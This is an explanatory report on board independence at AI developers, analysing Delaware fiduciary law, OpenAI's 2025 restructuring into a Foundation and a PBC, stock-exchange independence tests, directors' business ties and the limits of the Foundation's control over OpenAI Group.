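# Board independence at AI developers: shared nonprofit and company directors, and investor board seats

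## Background: boards, nonprofits and companies with a public mission

Board independence is the freedom of an organization's directors to judge its conduct on the merits, without ties that bias them. At most companies, the usual worry is that directors are too close to the managers they supervise. At the AI developers OpenAI and Anthropic, another worry is whether directors will hold the company to the public purpose written into its charter. Both companies have given a body other than their investors the power to choose directors who will do this. How well this works depends a good deal on who those directors are and which other boards they sit on.

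### What a board does

A corporation acts through its board of directors, a small group that normally decides by majority vote. OpenAI and Anthropic are both Delaware corporations, and under the Delaware Code's *Directors and Officers*, the board manages a corporation's business or directs those who do. In a large company, the board nearly always directs others. It chooses and can dismiss the chief executive, and it approves the biggest decisions. *The Delaware Way*, a plain-language guide from the State of Delaware, lists long-term strategy and hiring and firing executives among the board's tasks, and adds that some major transactions also need the stockholders' consent. A board can also hand part of its work to a committee of its members.

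A company's stockholders ordinarily elect its directors, and holders of a majority of the voting shares can usually remove them without giving a reason. Stockholders have little control beyond this, and, as a corporate law text on Open Casebook stresses, owning shares gives them no right to run the business. Delaware law lets a company's certificate of incorporation (its founding charter) depart from the one-share-one-vote pattern by giving a single class of stock the right to elect one or more directors. OpenAI and Anthropic have each used this provision to create a special class of shares with the power to choose directors, and have placed those shares with a body that has a public mission.

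Directors owe a fiduciary duty under the law. A textbook from Lumen Learning defines a fiduciary as "a person to whom power is entrusted for another's benefit". The duty has two parts, care and loyalty. Care requires directors to inform themselves before they decide, though Delaware courts generally intervene only when directors have been grossly negligent. Loyalty requires them to put the interests of the body they serve ahead of their own.

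What follows focuses on directors' duty of loyalty because it largely determines how a court reviews their decisions. If most of the directors have no conflicting interest in a decision, and they make it carefully and in good faith, a Delaware court will not second-guess it, even if it turns out badly. Lawyers call this the business judgment rule. If most of the directors do have a conflicting interest, they may lose that protection, and the court will generally require them to show that a self-dealing transaction was entirely fair to the corporation. Directors owe loyalty to different parties depending on the organization's legal form.

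### Three legal forms

In an ordinary company, the directors owe their duties to the corporation and its stockholders. *Fiduciary Duties of the Board of Directors* (2023), a practice note for lawyers, describes directors as agents who must act in the stockholders' best interests. They have wide discretion about how to seek profit and can spend money on safety or on good relations with the public, but the justification for that spending is its benefit to the company and its owners. Stockholders can enforce the duty, often through a derivative suit, in which a stockholder sues the directors on the corporation's behalf. A member of the public injured by the company's product may have other claims against the company, but normally can't sue the directors for breach of fiduciary duty.

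A nonprofit can earn money, but it has no stockholders or other owners to pay it out to. Its directors answer to the purpose in its charter and to the people that purpose is meant to benefit. Some nonprofits have voting members who elect the directors, while in many others the sitting directors pick new ones. The beneficiaries are usually too scattered to go to court, and the law generally gives them no right to do so, so the state's attorney general acts for them. Along with other duties, this official does the job that stockholders and their lawyers do at an ordinary company. In OpenAI's case, the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) identifies the beneficiaries as "all of humanity".

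The public benefit corporation (PBC) falls between a nonprofit and an ordinary company, but it is closer to the company because it is for-profit and has stockholders. Under the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations*, its certificate must name at least one specific public benefit. Its directors must balance three things, which the statute does not rank: the stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects, and the named benefit.

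This balancing duty allows directors to put the mission ahead of profit but does much less to make them do so. Directors satisfy their duties if their decision about the balance is informed and disinterested, and if a person of sound judgment could approve it. The named benefit does not create a duty to the public beneficiaries, and they cannot sue to enforce the balance. Only stockholders can sue, and only if they hold at least 2% of the shares or, in a company listed on a national exchange, the lesser of 2% and $2 million worth.

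Those thresholds are very different in practice. OpenAI's company has not listed its shares. OpenAI's *Our structure* values a 26% stake at about $130 billion, which implies that the whole company was worth roughly $500 billion in October 2025. A plaintiff would therefore have needed about $10 billion of stock. Anthropic is now listed. It priced its shares at $83 in November 2026 (Anthropic, 2026), and at that price about 24,100 shares are enough. In either company the plaintiffs must be stockholders, who may have little reason to complain that the directors gave too much weight to stockholders' financial interests. A stockholder that is itself bound to the mission could have more reason to sue, and one of OpenAI's largest stockholders is.

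### OpenAI's structure in three steps

OpenAI began in 2015 as a Delaware nonprofit. Its mission is still to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity. AGI is, roughly, AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work.

In 2019 OpenAI created a "capped-profit" subsidiary to pay for larger-scale research. Investors could earn a return up to a limit, and anything above the limit belonged to the nonprofit, whose board governed both organizations. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), by a former OpenAI employee and several legal and policy advocates critical of the restructuring, calls this "management-level" control, meaning that the nonprofit was responsible for running the business as well as for choosing who ran it. In November 2023 the board used that power to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman, who returned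 within days.

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed a different version of the third step, in which the business would become a PBC and the nonprofit would do charitable work in fields such as health care, education and science. The nonprofit would have kept some shares but would no longer have overseen the business. In May 2025, after pressure from the attorneys general of Delaware and California, OpenAI dropped the plan to end the nonprofit's oversight.

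A compromise took effect on October 28, 2025. The nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation, and the business became OpenAI Group PBC, with the same mission. Taylor (2025), the chair of OpenAI's board, announced the change in *Built to benefit everyone* and wrote that the nonprofit "remains in control of the for-profit". It does, but in a different way. The Foundation's special Class N shares let it appoint and remove every director of OpenAI Group. It also keeps the Safety and Security Committee (SSC), a committee of its own board that can delay or halt the release of a model. OpenAI Group's board now makes most other business decisions. Not For Private Gain calls this "a significant downgrade" from the control the nonprofit had before, but also a large improvement on the December 2024 plan. Both judgments seem right, and much of the disagreement about OpenAI's structure depends on whether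 people compare it with the nonprofit's earlier control or with that plan.

The profit caps also ended, and the Foundation now holds ordinary equity, whose value rises and falls with other shareholders' stakes. At the closing, the Foundation had 26% of OpenAI Group, Microsoft had roughly 27%, and employees, former employees and other investors had the remaining 47%. The Foundation also received a warrant, a right to obtain more shares if the share price rises more than tenfold after 15 years. By December 2026 the Foundation had become the largest charity in the United States, with $167 billion, according to a New York Times report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026). So the Foundation, which is supposed to restrain the company when the mission requires it, also has a very large financial interest in the company's growth, and would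 have one even if it and OpenAI Group had no directors in common.

The OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group share most of their directors. At the closing, every Foundation director except Zico Kolter, who chairs the SSC, also sat on OpenAI Group's board. In September 2026 the Foundation added a second nonprofit-only director, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano. Kolter and Christiano can attend OpenAI Group's board meetings as observers but cannot vote. *OpenAI Report Card*, a campaign page from October 2026, counts 11 Foundation directors, which leaves nine who serve on both boards, including Taylor, who chairs both.

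*OpenAI signals potential stock market debut while weighing private-company advantages* (Wehner, 2026) reported in June that OpenAI had confidentially filed for a stock market listing but had not decided on the timing. In its September review, Not For Private Gain (2026) asked OpenAI to confirm that the Foundation would keep its power over the company's board after a listing.

### The 2025 agreements

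Two state attorneys general could influence OpenAI's planned conversion because OpenAI was legally a charity. Kathy Jennings of Delaware represents the beneficiaries of nonprofits incorporated in that state, and she opened a review in October 2024 after news of the plan. Rob Bonta of California had a role because his state's law makes his office responsible for protecting charitable assets, including those of nonprofits incorporated elsewhere that do business or hold assets in California (California Attorney General, *Memorandum of Understanding*, 2025). OpenAI has its headquarters there. Bonta's office investigated for about a year and a half, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025).

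Both officials agreed, on conditions, not to object to the restructuring, but neither endorsed it. The conditions are in the 2025 agreements, which consist of a memorandum between OpenAI and California, dated October 27, 2025, and a Statement of No Objection that Delaware issued the next day. Broadly, the conditions preserve the Foundation's power over OpenAI Group's board and exempt safety and security decisions from the PBC's usual balancing, so the directors may consider only the mission when making them.

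Attorneys general supervise nonprofits but have no comparable role over public benefit corporations, so their general authority over the business shrank when the nonprofit stopped managing it directly. In exchange, they got specific written commitments. Disputes under the California memorandum go to a San Francisco court, and the memorandum ends only if both sides agree in writing.

### Anthropic

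Anthropic is a single company with one board and no nonprofit above it. It is a Delaware PBC whose stated public benefit is the responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit. Its board is chosen in an unusual way. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed before it sold shares to the public, the Long-Term Benefit Trust generally elects and removes a majority of the directors. The trustees are meant to have no financial interest in the company, and the trust's special shares carry no economic rights. A company owned by Anthropic's seven co-founders holds another special share, with 50.1% of the vote on matters that go to stockholders generally, including the election of the remaining directors. People who bought stock in the public offering therefore have little say over who governs the company, although the directors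 must weigh their financial interests.

### Two questions about who sits on the board

Two questions about board independence are how a nonprofit's oversight of a company changes when the same people sit on both boards, and whether investors should sit on the boards that govern a mission-driven developer. These involve different mechanisms, though people often treat them as a single complaint about conflicts of interest.

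Shared directors make it unclear who is overseeing whom. When the Foundation's board considers whether OpenAI Group's board is doing its job, nine of the 11 directors are assessing a board on which they also serve. As Foundation directors they owe their duty to the mission and the public, but as company directors they must, on most matters, also weigh the stockholders' returns. This is a problem even if none of them owns shares. Not For Private Gain doubts that even conscientious directors acting in good faith could consistently keep the two roles separate, and argues that if the shared directors are loyal mainly to the company, the Foundation's power to appoint and remove the company's board means very little. OpenAI says the overlap avoids "fragmented governance". This argument has some merit, since a separate board that knew little about the company could not oversee it well either.

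An investor director who works for a fund with billions of dollars in the company has a financial reason to favor the more profitable decision. In an ordinary company this is hardly an objection, because the board is supposed to look after stockholders' returns. In a public benefit corporation, those returns are still one of the three interests that directors must balance, and the Delaware statute provides that owning stock does not by itself give a director a conflict of interest in balancing them. An investor director can therefore act lawfully and still push the board toward profit, most obviously when it is deciding whether to delay a profitable model on safety grounds.

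A company can have shared directors without investor board seats, or the reverse. OpenAI could bar every investor from both boards and still have nine people overseeing themselves, or it could fully separate the boards and give investors half the seats at OpenAI Group. Anthropic has only one board, so it cannot have shared directors in the way OpenAI does, but it still has to decide how many board seats to give investors.

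## What makes a director independent

An independent director is usually one who does not work for the company. At a mission-driven developer, a director also needs some freedom from firms that do business with the company, from its investors, and from any other board the director sits on. A director can easily have one kind of freedom and lack another. Robin Vince, who runs the bank BNY, is not an OpenAI employee, but his bank is an OpenAI customer. Sam Altman runs OpenAI but owns no stock in it directly, so a rule that OpenAI announced in 2019 would leave him free to vote on payouts to investors. Nicole Seligman has no reported business with OpenAI, but she sits on both the Foundation's board and the board that the Foundation oversees.

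No formal test covers all of these ties. The stock exchanges have the most precise tests, which are mainly meant to prevent boards from being too friendly to the chief executive.

### The stock exchange rules

These rules do not yet bind OpenAI Group because it has not listed its shares, but they may soon. Dina (2026), in *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms*, called the July appointment of Vince and another bank CEO the clearest sign so far in OpenAI's governance that a listing is coming.

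The New York Stock Exchange (NYSE) requires most listed companies to have a majority of independent directors. A company's board must decide that each of these directors has no material relationship with the company, either directly or as a partner, shareholder or officer of an organization that deals with it. Under the exchange's rules, some ties disqualify a director regardless of the board's judgment. A director is not independent if they have worked for the company in the past three years, or if their current employer does too much business with it. Perkins Coie's *Public Company Handbook* gives the threshold as payments in either direction of more than $1 million or 2% of the employer's gross revenues, whichever is greater, in any of the past three fiscal years. The same limit applies to business with a company where a close relative of the director is an executive officer.

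The limit is 2% of the other company's revenues, so large firms can spend far more than small ones. A bank with revenues of $20 billion could buy $400 million of AI services from OpenAI Group every year, and its chief executive would still be within the limit. For a startup with revenues of $100 million, the limit is $2 million. This approach makes sense if the worry is that a director's own firm depends on the relationship, but it does much less to address a big customer's influence over the company.

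Nasdaq, the other large American exchange, sets its limit at the greater of $200,000 or 5% of the gross revenues of the company receiving the money. When the director's firm is the customer, that company is OpenAI Group. If OpenAI Group had revenues of $20 billion, a customer could pay it $1 billion a year and the customer's chief executive could still count as independent. So if the startup above spent $5 million a year on OpenAI's models, its chief executive would fail the NYSE's test but pass Nasdaq's.

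Neither exchange treats owning shares in the company, even a large stake, as disqualifying by itself. This is reasonable at an ordinary company, where a large stake gives a director good reason to monitor the managers. At a company with a mission, though, a large stake is one of the ties that people worry about most.

Both exchanges exempt a company from the requirement to have a mostly independent board if a single holder has more than half of the votes for directors. The Foundation alone appoints OpenAI Group's directors, so OpenAI Group could probably claim the exemption if it listed. Its duty to have a mostly independent board would then come only from the 2025 agreements.

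If an AI developer listed its shares on a stock exchange, its board's findings about which directors are independent would carry more weight in court. Since 2025, section 144 of Delaware's corporation law has required courts to presume that a listed company's director is disinterested in a transaction if the board has found the director independent under exchange rules and the director is not a party to the transaction. A stockholder needs substantial, specific facts to show otherwise.

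### Directors who own stock

OpenAI used to have a much stricter rule about ownership than the exchanges do. When it set up its capped-profit partnership in March 2019, OpenAI (2019) announced that only a minority of the nonprofit's directors could hold financial stakes in the partnership at one time. It also said that "only board members without such stakes can vote" on decisions where the interests of the limited partners (investors and employees) might conflict with the mission, including all decisions about payouts to them.

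The nonprofit's board then had eight members, three of them employees. A minority of eight is at most three, so at least five directors would always have been able to vote on a payout. The main advantage of a rule like this is that nobody has to judge whether a director's stake is big enough to sway them.

The rule also covered only stakes in OpenAI's partnership, not in its suppliers or customers, so a director could have owned a large part of a supplier and voted without restriction. The announcement did not explain whether a charity's stake counted as its founder's, which mattered because the charitable foundation of Reid Hoffman, a director, was one of the partnership's investors. For decisions other than payouts, someone still had to judge whether there was a conflict.

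OpenAI wrote at the time that it might change the details of the structure. OpenAI Group has since replaced the partnership, and the California Attorney General's memorandum does not limit how many directors may own OpenAI Group stock.

Delaware law is much more permissive about ownership than the 2019 rule was. Under section 365(c) of the Delaware Code, owning stock does not "alone" give a PBC director a conflict of interest in the balancing decision. A practical reason for this is that companies commonly pay directors partly in stock, so if every holding created a conflict, few PBC boards could make that decision disinterestedly.

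The section has an exception for holdings that would create a conflict in an ordinary company. For example, a director who owns mostly preferred shares has a conflict in either kind of company when voting on a sale that pays preferred stockholders more at the expense of everyone else. Expecting to get richer if the company grows does not alone create a conflict.

Section 365(c) also protects directors who fail to properly balance stockholders' interests with the other interests they must consider. If they have no conflict of interest, the failure does not count as bad faith or disloyalty in deciding whether they can be shielded from damages or reimbursed for legal costs, unless the company's certificate provides otherwise. Under this default, a director with a large holding who always sides with the stockholders runs little risk of paying for it personally.

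Whether directors are disinterested became more important in July 2026. Cooley's *Court Holds Revlon Duties Don't Apply to PBC in Change-of-Control Transaction* (2026) describes a decision by Vice Chancellor Nathan Cook of the Delaware Court of Chancery in *Drakes Landing Associates v. Tilden Park Capital Management*. When an ordinary company's board sells control, courts generally apply the *Revlon* standard and examine whether the directors reasonably sought the best price. Cook held that the court could not apply this standard to the directors of a public benefit corporation (PBC), because the law requires them to balance price against other interests. A stockholder who objects to the sale of a PBC therefore can't rely on *Revlon* and has more reason to challenge the directors' independence, on which their statutory protection depends.

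Section 365(c) may not cover OpenAI Group's safety decisions, because it applies to decisions that involve balancing, and the 2025 agreements rule out balancing on safety and security. Read literally, the section would not protect a director who owns stock and votes against delaying a dangerous model. It is unclear whether a court would read it that way or would treat an ordinary shareholding as harmless in safety decisions too.

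### California's limit on paid directors

Section 5227 of the California Corporations Code allows no more than 49% of a charity's directors to be "interested persons", meaning people whom the charity has paid within the past 12 months for work other than serving as a director, and their close relatives. The section applies to charities that California calls nonprofit public benefit corporations, which are a different legal form from for-profit PBCs.

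Section 5227's limit on paid directors probably does not apply to the Foundation, because the Foundation is a Delaware corporation and the section governs nonprofits formed under California law. The California Attorney General's authority over out-of-state charities comes from a separate statute. The Attorney General's memorandum fits this reading, since it describes the duties of the Foundation's directors under Delaware law and does not mention a limit on paid directors.

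Even if section 5227 applied, OpenAI would easily meet it. On a board of 11, five directors could be interested persons. Altman, the only employee on the board, might not count because he works for the company rather than the Foundation. A director whose firm buys OpenAI's products would not count, because the firm pays OpenAI rather than being paid by it. The limit is useful for stopping charity directors from voting themselves salaries, but critics do not accuse OpenAI's directors of doing that.

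### OpenAI Group's board as judge of its own members

Paragraph 15 of the California memorandum, which now binds OpenAI, requires a majority of OpenAI Group's directors to be independent. Under its test, an independent director cannot be an employee or a member of management, or have any relationship or interest that "could compromise their judgment".

Taken alone, those words are stricter than the exchange rules, because they cover any relationship that could affect a director's judgment, however small the sums. But paragraph 15 leaves the matter to "the determination of the PBC Board", meaning OpenAI Group's own directors. The NYSE also relies on a board's judgment, but it adds fixed exclusions that the board cannot waive. Paragraph 15 has only one such exclusion, for employees and managers. It sets no limit on payments and no waiting period for former employees, and it does not require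 the board to publish its findings.

Paragraph 16 requires OpenAI Group to have conflict-of-interest policies, governance guidelines and three committees made up solely of independent directors. The committees deal with audit and risk, executive pay, and nominations and governance. If the board applies the same standard to these committees as to its overall count of independent directors, a generous reading of "independent" also affects who checks the accounts and sets the chief executive's pay.

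Directors with business ties to OpenAI can vote on whether such ties compromise a director's judgment. This need not involve bad faith, and boards of listed companies also judge their own members. But listed companies must name their independent directors in public filings and describe the relationships the board considered. Not For Private Gain (2026) found in September that OpenAI had not disclosed its standard for independence, the details of its conflict policy, or even whether the three committees existed. It asked OpenAI to publish the standard, the names of the independent directors and the committees' membership in its first annual report on the mission.

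This seems a modest request, since OpenAI could meet it in a page. Until it does, outsiders can't tell whether the board applies paragraph 15 strictly or just counts every director except the chief executive as independent.

OpenAI publishes a list that describes every director of the Foundation except Altman as independent. The list gives no standard for independence, and it covers the Foundation's board, whereas paragraph 15 concerns OpenAI Group's board. The Foundation has some power to push for a stricter standard, since OpenAI Group cannot amend its governance guidelines without the Foundation's written approval, but most of the people who would have to insist on that standard would be subject to it themselves.

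### Altman's investments and OpenAI's recusals

Altman's outside investments are the best documented of the disputed ties, because of Elon Musk's lawsuit over OpenAI's conversion. Reuters' *OpenAI chief Altman has over $2 billion stake in companies* (2026) describes a document that Musk's lawyers showed in court in May. It listed the value, at the end of 2025, of Altman's holdings in nine companies that had done business with OpenAI. The largest was a $1.7 billion stake in Helion Energy, which is trying to build a fusion power plant. He also held stakes worth $633 million in the payments company Stripe and $258 million in Retro Biosciences, which develops anti-aging drugs.

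Musk's claims included breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment, and Altman rejected them. Ten Republican attorneys general asked the Securities and Exchange Commission to scrutinize OpenAI's documents before a listing, and a House committee asked Altman about OpenAI's policies on conflicts of interest. Neither request is a finding that Altman did anything wrong.

Altman fails the independence test in paragraph 15 because he is the chief executive, regardless of his investments. The investments still matter because he votes on both boards and has a great deal of influence over which deals OpenAI pursues.

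Altman testified that he had recused himself from key discussions with companies in which he had invested. OpenAI signed its first agreement with Helion in 2024, while he was on Helion's board, and he testified that he was "recused from it on both sides" and did not sign it. But he also testified that in late 2022 he had asked OpenAI's board to look into working with Helion and had vouched for it as a good deal. He left Helion's board in March 2026 as the two companies explored a larger deal.

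OpenAI's partnership with Reddit in May 2024 followed a similar pattern. Altman was then a large shareholder in Reddit, with a stake worth more than $600 million on the day Reddit went public that year. Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, said that Altman had an "obvious conflict" in leading the negotiations. Altman replied that other people had been in the room and that OpenAI had decided its board would approve any final terms. He called this "a well-discussed standard corporate recusal", according to Reuters.

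Recusal came late in both deals, though it may well be standard. Altman stayed out of the final decisions, but he had already recommended Helion to the board and taken part in the talks with Reddit. By the time a board votes on a deal, someone has usually chosen the partner and settled most of the terms, so it would be safer for a conflicted director to stay out from the first conversation. This is hard to arrange when the director is also the chief executive, because the employees who take over the negotiation still report to him and probably know what he owns.

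### The other directors' business ties

Adam D'Angelo has reported ties to two companies that do business with OpenAI. He runs Quora, whose chatbot platform Poe is a major OpenAI customer, according to Not For Private Gain. *OpenAI Report Card* cites evidence from the Musk case that he also has a personal stake in the chipmaker Cerebras. It says OpenAI signed a $20 billion contract with Cerebras about two months after the California memorandum, while D'Angelo, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, all held Cerebras equity. Reuters reported a $10 billion computing deal with Cerebras, so the two accounts may describe different stages of the relationship.

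The campaigners call this part of a "pattern of self-dealing", which goes further than the facts they give. Holding equity in a supplier gives a director a conflict of interest. Whether the conflict did any harm depends on who took part in the decision and whether the price was fair. The size of the stake matters too. Altman's stake in Cerebras was worth $3.2 million, far less than his stake in Helion, although a contract of this size could make the Cerebras stake much more valuable. The campaigners don't give a value for D'Angelo's stake.

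The NYSE's limit on payments would not apply to D'Angelo's Cerebras stake, because he is an investor in Cerebras and not an employee. OpenAI's board would have to consider the stake under the vaguer test of a material relationship. He is Quora's chief executive, so the limit would apply to whatever Quora pays OpenAI.

Bret Taylor chairs both boards and is also chief executive of Sierra, which builds chatbots with OpenAI's models. OpenAI counts Sierra among its "Frontier Partners", according to *OpenAI Report Card*. Sierra has an interest in the price of OpenAI's models and in how soon it can use new ones, so a delayed release could directly affect its business. It could also easily spend more than 2% of its revenues on the models. If OpenAI Group listed on the NYSE, Taylor might have more trouble than any other director meeting the payments limit, though this depends on figures that Sierra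 does not publish.

Vince joined both boards in July 2026 with David Vélez, the founder and chief executive of the digital bank Nubank. In its announcement, the OpenAI Foundation praised their experience leading large institutions through technological change but did not mention that both banks are OpenAI customers. Not For Private Gain pointed out these customer relationships, citing customer profiles on OpenAI's website.

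The customer relationships are probably the weakest of the disputed ties. A large bank can buy a lot of software without depending on the seller, and it could buy from a competitor instead. The appointments also brought useful experience. Vince was once chief risk officer at Goldman Sachs, and that background could help a board that has to judge unfamiliar dangers. Still, OpenAI could easily have disclosed the customer relationships when it announced the appointments.

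Adebayo Ogunlesi's firm, Global Infrastructure Partners, is a partner in a $30 billion fund for AI data centers. Not For Private Gain lists this as a tie to OpenAI's market, but the exchanges' payment limits would apply only if money passed between his firm and OpenAI Group. The tie could matter more to the mission than a supply contract does, because such a fund does well when the whole industry grows quickly, and the Foundation's directors may one day have to consider whether OpenAI should slow down.

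### The tests applied to the directors

The table below shows whether each of the Foundation's 11 directors was independent in December 2026. The NYSE column shows whether each would count as independent if OpenAI Group were listed there. "Unknown" means that the public record described above is not enough to tell.

| Director | Votes on OpenAI Group's board | Employee or manager | Reported business tie | NYSE limit on payments | Owns stock in OpenAI Group |
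| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sam Altman | Yes | Yes | Stakes in companies that deal with OpenAI | Not independent in any case, as an employee | Not directly |
| Bret Taylor | Yes | No | Runs Sierra, which uses OpenAI's models | Unknown | Unknown |
| Adam D'Angelo | Yes | No | Runs Quora, a customer; reported stake in Cerebras | Unknown for Quora; does not cover the Cerebras stake | Unknown |
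| Adebayo Ogunlesi | Yes | No | His firm is a partner in an AI data-center fund | Unknown | Unknown |
| David Vélez | Yes | No | Runs Nubank, a customer | Unknown | Unknown |
| Robin Vince | Yes | No | Runs BNY, a customer | Unknown | Unknown |
| Sue Desmond-Hellmann | Yes | No | None reported | Unknown | Unknown |
| Paul Nakasone | Yes | No | None reported | Unknown | Unknown |
| Nicole Seligman | Yes | No | None reported | Unknown | Unknown |
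| Zico Kolter | No | No | None reported | Does not apply | Unknown |
| Paul Christiano | No | No | Unknown | Does not apply | Unknown |

The last column matters for both the 2019 rule and section 365(c), but it is nearly empty because Altman is the only director whose position is known. The 2019 rule would have let him vote on payouts to investors even though he is the chief executive and has billions of dollars in other companies that deal with OpenAI. The Foundation appoints OpenAI Group's whole board, so no investor elects any of the 11 directors, but directors could still own shares themselves or work for a firm that does.

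Whether OpenAI Group complies with paragraph 15 depends on how strictly the board reads it. OpenAI Group has nine voting directors, so it needs five independent ones. If only employees and managers are ruled out, eight are independent and the company complies. Not For Private Gain accepts that OpenAI meets the requirement on this narrow definition, but it counts six directors with commercial ties to OpenAI or its market: Altman, Taylor, D'Angelo, Ogunlesi, Vélez and Vince. If all six are ruled out, only three are independent and the company is in breach.

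A reading between these seems more sensible. A bank's purchases and a share in a data-center fund are weaker ties than running a company that sells products built on OpenAI's models. If only Altman, Taylor and D'Angelo failed the test, six independent directors would remain and OpenAI Group would still comply. It would fall short only if at least four directors besides Altman failed. On the public evidence, OpenAI Group probably meets paragraph 15, but by a narrower margin than OpenAI's own list of independent directors suggests.

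Judged by business ties, Desmond-Hellmann, Nakasone and Seligman are the most independent of the nine directors. None of them is a manager, and Not For Private Gain lists no commercial ties for any of them. All three also sit on the Foundation's board, but the exchange rules, section 365(c) and paragraph 15 all allow a director to be fully independent while overseeing a board he or she sits on.

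## How a nonprofit controls a company whose directors it shares

The Foundation controls OpenAI Group mainly by choosing its directors. It can also block a short list of major changes, and its Safety and Security Committee can hold back a model. This gives the Foundation a lot of formal control, but nine of the 11 people who exercise it also sit on the company board they are meant to control, and nearly all of the Foundation's money is in the company's stock.

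### What the Class N stock does

A majority of the Foundation's directors chooses OpenAI Group's directors. Those directors choose and supervise the chief executive, who runs the company. If the Foundation's board thinks a business decision is bad for the mission, it can't simply reverse the decision, but it can remove the directors who made it and appoint people who will reverse it. OpenAI says the board can do this "at any time".

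The Foundation's power to replace OpenAI Group's directors works more slowly than the power the nonprofit had in November 2023, when its board dismissed Altman directly. If the Foundation's board wanted to dismiss him today and OpenAI Group's board refused, the Foundation would have to replace enough of the nine directors to get five votes for dismissal. It would eventually succeed if it persisted, because nobody else can appoint directors.

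Paragraph 7 of the California Attorney General's memorandum lists six things that OpenAI Group cannot do without the Foundation's written approval. Three are amending its governance guidelines, changing the mission in its certificate, and selling itself or a material part of its assets. The other three restrictions protect the Class N stock. OpenAI Group needs approval to issue more of it, to create other stock with votes in director elections, or to change its certificate or bylaws in a way that hurts the Class N holder in particular. The rule on new voting stock exempts Class B common stock, which the company can use to pay for acquisitions without approval.

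These approvals cover the company's structure and very little of its business. The list does not include the budget, data-center contracts, lobbying, military work or the choice of chief executive. Going public is not on the list either, although it would probably involve changes to the certificate that need consent.

The Foundation's board can also give up the Class N stock. Paragraph 2 leaves that decision entirely to the board, which normally acts by majority vote. Giving up the stock would almost certainly count as a change of control, so the Foundation would have to notify California's attorney general 21 days before consenting. The memorandum does not give the attorney general a veto, but the attorney general could still sue if they thought the directors were betraying the charity.

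### Removal by the other stockholders

Only the Foundation can appoint directors, but other stockholders can help remove them. According to Not For Private Gain, which cites the company's certificate, stockholders can remove a director by a two-thirds vote. The other stockholders cannot remove more than a third of the board (three directors on a board of nine) in any 12-month period.

A two-thirds vote is hard to reach while the Foundation is a large stockholder. Suppose each share carries one vote and the holdings are those of October 2025: 26% for the Foundation, 27% for Microsoft and 47% for everyone else. If the Foundation voted against a removal, the others would need about 90% of the remaining shares. They could not succeed without Microsoft, since everyone else has only 47%.

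Even if investors voted to remove a company director, the Foundation would fill the vacant seat. A shared director removed this way would stay on the Foundation's board as a nonprofit-only director. If investors had removed the director for giving the mission too much weight, that person would then be free to consider only the mission.

Not For Private Gain argues that any such power weakens the Foundation's control. It does, because directors who want to keep their seats have a reason to avoid angering investors. But it seems to weaken control much less than sharing directors does, because removing a director requires broad agreement among investors, and the Foundation chooses the replacement.

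### Nine people on two boards

The number of shared directors has grown since the restructuring, though their proportion has fallen slightly.

| Date | Foundation directors | Also on OpenAI Group's board | Nonprofit-only | Votes needed on the Foundation's board |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| October 2025 | 8 | 7 | 1 | 5 |
| July 2026 | 10 | 9 | 1 | 6 |
| September 2026 | 11 | 9 | 2 | 6 |

The two bank chief executives arrived in July, and Dina reported that they joined both boards. Christiano was appointed in September, and OpenAI had announced no further change by early December 2026. Throughout this period, every member of OpenAI Group's board was also a Foundation director.

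OpenAI originally said an existing Foundation director would give up a seat on OpenAI Group's board. California's memorandum also refers to a "current" director. The Delaware Department of Justice asked only for two Foundation directors who do not serve on the company's board. Recruiting Christiano clearly satisfies Delaware's request. It probably satisfies California's memorandum too, unless "current" meant someone who was already a director in October 2025.

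When everyone attends, a measure needs six votes to pass the Foundation's board. The nine shared directors can pass one on their own, even if three of them vote against it. Kolter and Christiano need the support of at least four shared directors to pass anything.

Kolter and Christiano, who sit only on the Foundation's board, could decide a dispute among the shared directors. If OpenAI Group's board approved a deal by five votes to four, the four who lost could take the matter to the Foundation's board. With Kolter and Christiano, they would have six votes out of 11, enough to replace some of the five. This could not have happened before September 2026. Three dissenters and Kolter would have had four votes out of eight in October 2025, and four dissenters and Kolter would have had five out of ten in July 2026. Both would have been ties, which are not enough to replace a director.

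So the second nonprofit-only director matters more than the overall proportions suggest, but only when the company's board splits five to four. If six of the nine favor the deal, the three dissenters and the two nonprofit-only directors have five of the 11 votes. Four of the nine would have to leave OpenAI Group's board for nonprofit-only directors to be a majority of the 11 by themselves.

### If every shared director stepped aside

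Directors with a conflict of interest usually recuse themselves, but this works badly when nearly the whole board has the same conflict. If all nine shared directors recused themselves from a decision about OpenAI Group, two people would be left to make it.

Under Delaware's default rules, two directors cannot act for a board of 11. A majority of the whole board, here six directors, must be present, and a majority of those present must vote in favor. Bylaws can lower the quorum to a third of the board, here four directors, but a decision would still need three votes. If the other nine directors attend but abstain, a decision needs six votes because all 11 directors are present. A nonprofit's certificate can set a different rule.

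The board's practical option is to delegate the decision to a committee, because section 144 of Delaware's corporation law can protect deals that a committee approves. When most of the board has a conflict, the committee must have at least two disinterested directors. The Foundation has exactly two nonprofit-only directors. Before September 2026 it had only Kolter, which would not have been enough. The shared directors would also have to vote to create the committee and decide what it could do.

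This problem is worse at OpenAI Group because all nine of its directors also serve on the Foundation's board. If they all stepped aside, no director would be left to represent the company.

### The law on duties to two bodies

Delaware holds people who sit on two boards to the same standard of loyalty as other directors. The leading case is *Weinberger v. UOP*, which the Delaware Supreme Court decided in 1983. A company called Signal owned 50.5% of UOP and wanted to buy the rest at $21 a share. Two people who sat on both boards used UOP's information to write a study for Signal. The study found that any price up to $24 would be a good investment, but they never showed it to UOP's other directors. The extra $3 a share would have been worth more than $17 million to UOP's minority stockholders.

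The court held that the two directors owed UOP their full loyalty even though they also owed it to Signal. It wrote that there was "no 'safe harbor' for such divided loyalties". The directors could have stayed out of the matter completely, or UOP could have had independent directors negotiate for it. Without either precaution, shared directors must do what is best for both companies and be able to show that the process and price were fair.

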